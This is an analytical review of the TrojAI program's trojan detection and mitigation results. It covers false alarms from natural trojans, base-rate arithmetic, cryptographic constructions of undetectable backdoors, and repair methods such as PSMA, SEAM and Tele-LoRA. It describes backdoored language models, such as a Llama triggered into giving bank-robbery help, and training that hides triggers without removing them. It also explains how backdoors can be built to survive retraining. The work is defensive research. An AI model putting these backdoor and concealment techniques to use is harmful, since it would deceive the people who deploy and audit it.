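The Sobol method required too many runs to be practical. FAST worked in some cases with 2,048 runs, and gave sensitivities of 0.98 to 0.99 for three of six listed models and almost zero for the others. But the detector in that trial had only one setting to vary when examining a model, so that setting had to account for nearly all of any change in its answer. The high values therefore provide little information about how large the changes were.

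A simpler trial was more useful. The testers varied one setting of an earlier Peraton detector for PDF malware, without retraining it, and plotted how much its output changed for each model. The output generally changed most for the models on which the detector was least accurate.

A buyer with no labelled models cannot retrain either detector or check which settings work, and has to trust the settings that the developers chose for NIST's models. The simpler trial suggests that the buyer could partly check an answer without labels by running the detector on the suspicious model at several settings and trusting the answer less if it keeps changing. This would not catch consistent mistakes, such as those the later Peraton detector apparently made on eight models at every value of two settings.

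## Scans of models nobody tampered with

Some clean models cause false alarms because they respond to something like a trigger. If cows stand on grass in nearly all of a classifier's training photographs, the classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and then label a horse in a meadow as a cow. A detector searching for changes that switch the model's answer could find the grass and report a trojan that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a "natural trojan" and use cows and grass as their example.

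### What counts as a natural trojan

The testers who studied image models preferred the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. They defined it as one or more features of the input that, when altered in a particular way, change the model's answer but not the correct answer. For example, putting grass behind a horse changes the model's answer, even though the animal is still a horse.

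Taken alone, this definition would also cover most adversarial examples. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, draw the line more sharply. Their definition covers planted and natural backdoors alike and has four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Adding the trigger makes it give a wrong answer.
- The same trigger, or the same fixed rule for producing one, works on most of the inputs it is meant to affect.
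- A person would still recognise the original object.

A typical adversarial example fails the third condition because an attacker calculates it for one input. It is also usually too faint to notice, whereas a natural trojan can be visible as long as the object remains recognisable. However, a "universal adversarial perturbation" is a single pattern that misleads a model on many images, and Tao and colleagues accept that it resembles a natural backdoor.

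### Clean models that half the teams flagged

To find natural vulnerabilities, the Johns Hopkins testers started with clean models that the detectors had wrongly flagged. For each of the first 12 rounds, they took every team's best submission and counted how many teams had classified each hidden model correctly. A clean model became a candidate if at least half the teams had flagged it. The table shows six of the rounds.

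| Round | Task | Clean test models | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2020 | Image classification | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Feb 2021 | Image classification | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| Mar 2021 | Sentiment of text | 252 | 36 | 14% |
| Jan 2022 | Three text tasks mixed | 216 | 22 | 10% |
| Aug 2022 | Object detection | 72 | 8 | 11% |
| Sep 2022 | Image classification | 108 | 1 | 1% |

Over all 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7 percent) were candidates. Some of this agreement between teams could be chance. If four detectors each wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean models and their errors were independent, two or more would agree on about 5 percent of the models.

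The testers then looked for properties that the candidates shared, such as architecture or training data. They compared the candidates in each round with 10,000 random groups of the same size, and counted a property as unusual if it set the candidates apart more than it did 95 percent of the random groups.

In February 2021, the only property that passed was the strength of adversarial training. Several properties passed in March 2021. Half of that round's 36 candidates had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 text collections. Those reviews may have taught the models bad shortcuts, or they may have differed from the text on which the detectors worked well.

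The link with adversarial training also appeared in other rounds, even though the testers had introduced adversarial training partly to reduce false alarms. But the evidence is weak, because about one property in 20 would pass the test by chance, the pattern did not appear in every round, and the detectors correctly cleared many models with strong adversarial training. The testers also had not yet checked whether any candidate contained an actual weakness.

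### Patches made to order

To search for weaknesses directly, the testers attacked the models of image-classification-sep2022, both clean and trojaned, in four steps:

1. Reproduce the way the training images were made, working around steps such as added rain and fog that would block a gradient search.
2. Choose a source class at random and put a patch on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture.
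3. Adjust the patch until the model misclassifies as many images as possible, and in a consistent way.
4. Repeat the attack five times with different random starting points and record the attack success rates.

They tried three patch sizes in each position. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5 to 15 percent of the sign, roughly the same as the polygons planted in that round.

Large patches in the corner worked on most models, apparently because the models treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small corner patches usually worked less than 20 percent of the time. Small patches on the sign itself worked more often on average.

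The pattern on the patch mattered too. When the testers replaced the optimised pattern with random noise or an unfamiliar sign, small patches on the sign almost always had a success rate below 10 percent. Black patches occasionally did better, but never as well as the optimised ones. Covering part of the sign was therefore rarely enough, and the models were vulnerable mainly to particular patterns.

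Clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, except that in some cases small patches on the sign fooled trojaned models over 80 percent of the time. In many of these cases, the search had found the planted trojan. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73 percent of the successful patches produced the same wrong answer as that trigger.

After the testers removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign had a success rate above 80 percent. The planted triggers almost always worked. (The final report's sentence about the 80 percent limit literally refers to the patches that did share a class, but those are the ones that had exceeded it.)

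The testers conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the program's scores. This round supports the first conclusion well. The second is much less certain, because the round had only one candidate among its 108 clean models, which gives little evidence about whether such weaknesses cause false alarms. The published charts also show the spread of success rates but not how many clean models or classes had a serious weakness.

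Tao and colleagues found a much stronger natural trigger in an ordinary image classifier they had downloaded. A patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture, about 22 × 22 pixels, made the model assign 94 percent of 50,000 test images to one wrong class. The planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6 percent of the picture.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the testers' findings. The TrojAI models had adversarial training, and the testers picked source classes at random. The 94 percent figure is a striking example from a search across many models. Still, it shows that a high success rate alone doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger.

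### Military bases at eight in the morning

In another study, the testers looked for misleading associations in satellite images. For instance, a classifier might learn that places with soccer fields are schools. The testers imagine someone building a soccer field on a military base so that the software labels the base a school.

They trained a classifier on a public collection of over a million satellite images in about 60 categories, and it reached 67 percent accuracy. For each category, they compared its error rates under different conditions. If the model is wrong on a share p of n images taken under one condition and a share p′ of n′ other images, the score is

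score = (p − p′) / √[ p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) ]

where p\* is the error rate for both groups together. If the model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 images in the first group and 300 of 1,000 in the second, the score is −5.2. Chance alone rarely gives a score beyond 2 in either direction.

The testers tried many ranges for each of four conditions (hour, month, cloud cover and map zone) and kept the range with the most extreme score. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 scored −14.3. A band of five map zones scored −15.5, with fewer errors inside the band than outside it.

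These scores are too extreme to be explained by the number of ranges tried. Trying more ranges makes extreme scores more likely, but with 288 possible ranges of hours, the most extreme score would be only about 3 if the hour made no difference.

However, the score measures how certain a difference is, not how large it is. With enough images, even a small difference in error rates produces a high score. The two results may also have the same cause. Imaging satellites often pass over places at a similar local time, so if the image times are in universal time, the hour partly depends on longitude.

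The testers call this analysis exploratory. They proposed future work that would score many clean models in the same way to see whether those with the worst weaknesses also cause the most false alarms.

### Language models and the word "tomatoes"

For language models, Reese and colleagues define natural trojans more broadly, to include any unintended harmful behaviour that comes from patterns in ordinary training data, such as a toxic reply to a certain style of question. Such a trojan may have no fixed trigger for a detector to reconstruct.

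Their study "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models" measured attention in models with planted trojans, as a first step towards similar work on natural ones. It did not search for natural trojans. One model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that gave harmful answers when the prompt ended in "CalatheaOrnata". The others were two trojaned versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which replied condescendingly when triggered by "thick" and "seriously". The researchers compared these two with a clean Gemma 2.

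The researchers first asked the Llama model for help robbing a bank, with and without the trigger. It agreed only when the prompt included the trigger, which received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Part of that share is an artefact, because the model splits the trigger into seven tokens and the researchers added up the attention on all seven.

The Gemma comparison was cleaner. In tests with five prompts for each trigger, the trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the clean model or the other trojaned one. This is evidence about planted trojans, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how common natural ones are in large language models.

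The evidence is better for smaller text models. Tao and colleagues downloaded an ordinary sentiment classifier and found that adding the word "tomatoes" could switch its answer for 90 percent of test samples from two film-review collections. In their example, the word turns a positive verdict into a negative one, although it has nothing to do with the film's quality.

"Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models" examined 56 downloaded models, including 40 for images and 14 for text. It found 315 natural backdoors, which nobody planted, with at least one in every model. The best existing scanner found only 65. The paper attributes natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

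If natural backdoors are this common, a search that finds every backdoor would flag every model, whether or not anybody had tampered with it. Four members of the group also worked on TrojAI's Purdue team, which had already tried to exclude natural triggers by comparing them with the ordinary differences between classes.

### If one model in a thousand is trojaned

False alarms matter far more in use, where trojans are probably rare, than they did on the program's evenly split test sets. Suppose that a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, and that 1 model in 1,000 is trojaned. In a collection of a million models,

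- 1,000 are trojaned, and the detector flags 900 of them
- 999,000 are clean, and the detector flags 99,900 of them

Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms are genuine, or about 1 in 112, compared with nine in ten on an evenly split test set.

A clean verdict is more useful because it lowers the chance of a trojan from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. The detector could work as a first filter if someone can examine the tenth of the collection that it flags.

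A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If both had the same error rates and their errors were independent, a model that both flagged would have a 7.5 percent chance of being trojaned. The chance would be lower if natural trojans caused both to flag the same clean models, which could easily happen.

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09 percent of clean models, or 1 in 1,110. The program's test sets were too small to demonstrate such a low rate. The largest had 252 clean models, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of over 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector met the requirement, testers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

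### Models from public repositories

People ran the program's detection methods on models from public repositories. In their review of threats, Reese and colleagues report that these experiments "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date". They do not say in that passage how many models were scanned or which detectors were used, and both affect how much the result means.

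The table shows how the example detector would perform in scans of different sizes, still assuming that 1 model in 1,000 is trojaned.

| Models scanned | Trojaned models expected | False alarms expected | Chance of flagging no trojaned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

A scan of 100 models would therefore provide almost no evidence that trojans are rare. A scan of 10,000 could provide strong evidence, but it would also produce about 1,000 false alarms. The result would then depend on how well somebody separated the genuine alarms from the false ones, as well as on the detector.

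The 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic for trojans unlike those in the rounds. Four detectors had perfect scores in the April 2024 language-model round. When the testers ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. Question-answering detectors did better, typically losing less than 0.05 in AUC on models with weaker triggers. An attacker who can try a trigger many times might accept one that works only occasionally.

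The finding also covers only coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, so it does not rule out a single trojaned model with few downloads. The repositories did contain models that ran malicious code on the user's computer, but these had no hidden triggers. Software that looks for trojans in a network's weights or outputs is not designed to find such code.

The result is therefore some evidence against a large, crude campaign to plant trojans in popular models, but much weaker evidence against the presence of a few carefully made trojans.

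### False alarms or real flaws?

Reese and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the program solved the problem of natural trojans. They write that natural weaknesses often led to false alarms, and that the program overcame this with statistical techniques and the patch attacks. But the testers who did that work did not prove what caused the false alarms, and the list of future research still includes a reliable way to tell planted trojans from natural ones.

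Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the buyer wants to know. If an intelligence agency needs to find out whether a supplier sabotaged its model, it would want a detector to ignore natural weaknesses, because flagging one could lead to a false accusation.

The origin of a weakness matters less to a buyer who only needs to know whether the model is safe to use. A small patch that misleads a model 94 percent of the time is dangerous however the weakness arose. An attacker can download a public model and search it for natural triggers without tampering with its training data. Reese and colleagues also accept this reading, and report that some of the program's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

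An attacker still gains by planting a trojan, because they can choose the trigger and the wrong answer it causes, and can make the trojan reliable. An attacker who relies on a natural weakness has to find one first, and it may not have the effect they want.

If natural trojans count as real flaws, far more of the alarms would be correct, which also removes much of the base-rate problem. But if nearly every model has such a flaw, as Tao and colleagues found, a buyer who rejected every flagged model would have almost nothing left to use. The buyer would need to know how easily someone could exploit each flaw and whether it can be repaired.

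## Removing trojans, and what theory says about detecting them

Repair, or mitigation, matters most for trojans that a buyer cannot detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such trojans can exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Reese and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that mitigation could be practical. TrojAI ran two mitigation rounds in 2024.

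### How to build an undetectable trojan

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a trojan, then sells customers advice on how to get approved by adjusting their applications, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount requested. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

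"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a construction that works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the construction does not hide the checker, so someone who inspects the network may notice it.

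TrojAI's detectors could read the weights, so the other construction is more relevant to the program. It covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ is the unit's list of random weights and bᵢ is a random constant. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these outputs. An honest company draws the weights from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Because of the pattern, adding a secret key to the input changes every gᵢ · x by about ½, plus or minus a whole number. Since

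cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every unit's output changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can detect the pattern unless it can also solve certain lattice problems. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and use them for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks, a more common type, based on a different hardness assumption.

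This second trojan is hard to find, but its key is easy to copy. The same key works on every input, so a bank that had the original and altered versions of one application could subtract one from the other to get the key.

### Why TrojAI's trojans were easier to find

Developers normally train every layer of a modern network, including the first. Goldwasser and colleagues call their method of hiding a trojan in a network's weights a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a trojan could survive further training. The attacker must also control the random numbers used to start training, which someone who only contributes bad data cannot do.

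TrojAI's testers planted trojans by poisoning training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think this method probably cannot produce undetectable trojans, because existing statistical defences can detect its traces. The detectors' high scores in the rounds are therefore compatible with the proof.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. If a model learns a secret rule for recognising triggers from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and learn the rule about equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance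 when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result is of limited use to the buyer in TrojAI, who has no examples of the trigger. It also applies to reconstructing the trigger rule, not to detecting or removing a trojan, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

### Removal without detection

The 2022 paper recommends research into neutralising trojans without detecting them, but its own method has serious limits. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

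The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (starting again from 0 after n − 1) but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to find x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61 percent of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly correct, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

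For a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, the method has four steps:

1. For the input in question, pick two random points on a straight line with it. Choose them so that each point, taken alone, is a typical input.
2. Run the model on both points.
3. Extend the straight line through the two answers to the original input.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

An attacker can corrupt the model's answer for any particular input, but corrupting the answers for a large share of inputs would lower the model's measured accuracy. The answers at random points are therefore usually accurate. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of times it runs the model doesn't depend on the number of input features. But it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. For a model with 100 features, the basic version guarantees an error below a chosen limit only if the model's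 own error on most inputs is 2,000 times smaller than that limit.

The paper gives similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the method produces a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. In each case, the method's output is essentially the same whether or not the original model contained a trojan.

These guarantees hold only if the true answers follow one of those simple patterns and the defender knows how inputs are distributed. Classifying photographs or answering questions does not obviously meet either condition. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could protect real models.

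### The fidelity score

TrojAI's teams took a more practical approach, which NIST tested in mitigation rounds. NIST gave each team's software a model, possibly with some sample data, without revealing whether the model contained a trojan. In one track, teams could return a corrected model, a procedure for screening or altering inputs, or both. Another track allowed only changes to the weights. NIST then tested the results on clean and triggered inputs that it had withheld.

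The main measure was fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If mitigation cuts the attack success rate from 1.0 to 0.2 and accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the two factors are 0.8 and 0.95, and fidelity is their product, 0.76. A method that stops every attack but halves the model's accuracy scores 0.5.

For a clean model, NIST sets the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. A method that changes nothing therefore scores 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one, so an average over both can look good even if the method removes no trojans.

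### Rejecting suspicious inputs

A system can leave the trojan in place and refuse inputs that seem to contain a trigger. SRI's Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA) does this by looking at activations, the outputs of the model's internal neurons:

1. Run the model on up to 300 clean reference images and record the activations.
2. Run it on the new image and record the same activations.
3. Feed both sets into a second network, which estimates whether the new image contains a trigger.
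4. Reject the image if it does.

Another version of PSMA corrects the activations so that the model gives the right answer, instead of rejecting the image. The table compares the results of both versions with those of simple weight pruning in the image round of June 2024.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of trojaned models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
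| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, but 0.94 fits the other figures better. Pruning stopped almost as many attacks as rejection did, but it left clean models only 51 percent accurate. This damage matters because a buyer who cannot tell which models contain trojans has to treat them all.

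PSMA needs few reference images. In a separate test on models from September 2022, it was correct on 81 percent of images with one reference image and 90 percent with 300. The type of image mattered more for the version that corrects activations. Attack success was 18 percent when the reference images came from the model's own task and 29 percent when they came from elsewhere.

The greater obstacle is the second network's training data. SRI used 288 models, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. The buyer in TrojAI has neither trojaned models nor triggers, so the 0.94 is weak evidence that PSMA would work for that buyer.

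Peraton's DUBIOUS does not need any trojaned models. It alters clean samples in many ways, records how the model's outputs change, and rejects a new input if the outputs change very differently when that input is altered. It is more accurate when its developers assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a colour filter, but an attacker could choose another kind.

### Cleaning the input

Instead of rejecting an input, a system can try to destroy the trigger in it. Boston University's group used blurring for this in the June 2024 round, because many triggers contain sharp, fine detail. The procedure is short:

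1. Replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
2. Run the unchanged model on the blurred image.

Suppose each pixel's new value in a row is half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A fine pattern of 0, 1, 0, 1 then becomes 0.5 everywhere, while a solid block of 1s stays the same except at its edges. The group also tried converting the image into frequencies, removing the high ones and converting it back.

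Reese and colleagues list no fidelity score for either version. Judging by the arithmetic, both would probably work poorly on some of TrojAI's own triggers. A large polygon of one colour would lose only its sharp edges, and a sepia filter would hardly change. Stronger blurring might disrupt the polygon, but it would also make real signs harder to read.

### Correcting the model

Correcting the weights has a practical advantage, since the buyer can use the repaired model without screening every input. Selective Amnesia (SEAM), from the Indiana University group, deliberately makes the model forget:

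1. Take a small set of clean inputs and give them random labels.
2. Retrain the model on them until it loses both its normal ability and its response to the trigger.
3. Retrain it on a small set of correctly labelled clean inputs to restore the normal ability.

The last step should not bring the trojan back, because the data contain no triggers. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed existing defences on image and text models, though they give no fidelity figure. They single out SEAM and ETF-FT, from the University of California San Diego, as promising.

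ETF-FT replaces the weights in a classifier's last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set, then retrains the other layers on a small amount of clean data. In the new layer, the rows of weights for any two classes are at the same angle to each other, which is 120 degrees when there are three classes. The group found that trojans disturb a similar symmetry that normally develops late in training. Replacing the weights also erases the enlarged row for the target class, which Fields and colleagues had used to detect trojans.

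An attacker can make a trojan survive retraining. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that ordinary gradient training never changes it, whatever data or training goal the buyer uses. A buyer who tried SEAM on such a model would notice that it had forgotten nothing, but the trojan would remain.

SRI developed Tele-LoRA to repair language models without retraining them, which takes a lot of memory. Tele-LoRA runs the model on harmless sentences and feeds the activations into a small network with about 30,000 adjustable parameters. This network predicts corrections, which the software merges into the model's weights. SRI first has to train the small network on models with known trojans.

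The evidence that Tele-LoRA works on unfamiliar models comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. A version trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also made a smaller Llama and a Gemma model more resistant to jailbreaks. This is weak evidence about trojans because, as Reese and colleagues point out, different models often share the same jailbreaks, whereas each trojaned model has its own trigger and behaviour.

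### The language-model round of October 2024

The best fidelity score in the language-model round was about 0.52. For this round, NIST replaced accuracy in the formula with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

That score may be only slightly better than doing nothing. A method that left every model unchanged would average 0.43 if 9 of the 21 hidden models were clean, and 0.48 if 10 were. With 9 clean models, an overall score of 0.52 means that the trojaned models averaged only about 0.16, assuming the clean ones lost no ability.

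MMLU also makes the score lenient towards methods that ruin a model. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent. If a model scored 60 percent before mitigation and can only guess afterwards, the second factor is still 0.42. The model would be useless to a buyer, but its fidelity would also be 0.42 if it never carried out the attack.

The gap between 0.94 for images and 0.52 for language models is partly due to SRI training PSMA on 288 models, while the language-model round had only two public ones. The tasks, trojans and accuracy measures also differed, so the gap alone does not show that language models are harder to repair.

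### What certified mitigation guarantees

None of the performer methods described above can rule out a trigger that their developers did not consider. Certified mitigation aims for a mathematical guarantee covering every trigger within a stated limit. The usual technique is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If two inputs differ by much less than the amount of noise, their averaged outputs must be almost the same. A small enough trigger therefore cannot change the averaged output much, whatever the trigger looks like and however the attacker built the model.

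More noise covers larger triggers but lowers accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that an attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that exceeds it, and that enough noise to stop a large trigger could make the model useless.

Smoothing also guarantees only that similar inputs get similar answers, not that the answers are right. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious trojans. They give the example of a tax authority whose fraud-detection model contains a secret list of favoured people. If the attacker makes the model approve every filing that resembles a favoured person's, smoothing, which averages the model's answers over similar filings, will still approve them.

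The certified methods that Reese and colleagues cite add noise during training, so someone who receives a finished model cannot use them without changing them. Reese and colleagues call for more research on guarantees and list no certified method among the results of the two rounds.

### Checking the repair without the trigger

NIST could calculate fidelity because it had the triggers. A buyer can measure how much accuracy the model lost in the repair, but can't measure the attack success rate without triggered inputs, and so can't tell a successful repair from one that left the trojan intact.

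The buyer could run a trigger-inversion detector before and after the repair. If the first scan finds a working trigger, the buyer can check whether it still works afterwards. But the model may contain other triggers, or the detector may have found only a rough copy of the real one. If the second scan finds nothing, the repair may have removed the trojan, or it may have made the trojan respond only to the exact trigger, which is harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe a similar result from Hubinger and colleagues, who trained trojaned language models to resist attacks. This training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

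A partial repair may not be enough either. Even in the best image result, 7 percent of attacks worked. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries ten times has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

The 2024 method for simple functions avoids this problem because its guarantee holds whether or not there was a trojan. However, the guarantee covers only the answers a model computes, not what the hardware does with them. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes HAMLOCK, an attack in which a slightly altered model only signals that a trigger is present, and malicious circuits in the chip change the answer. Inspecting the model alone therefore cannot show whether the system is safe.
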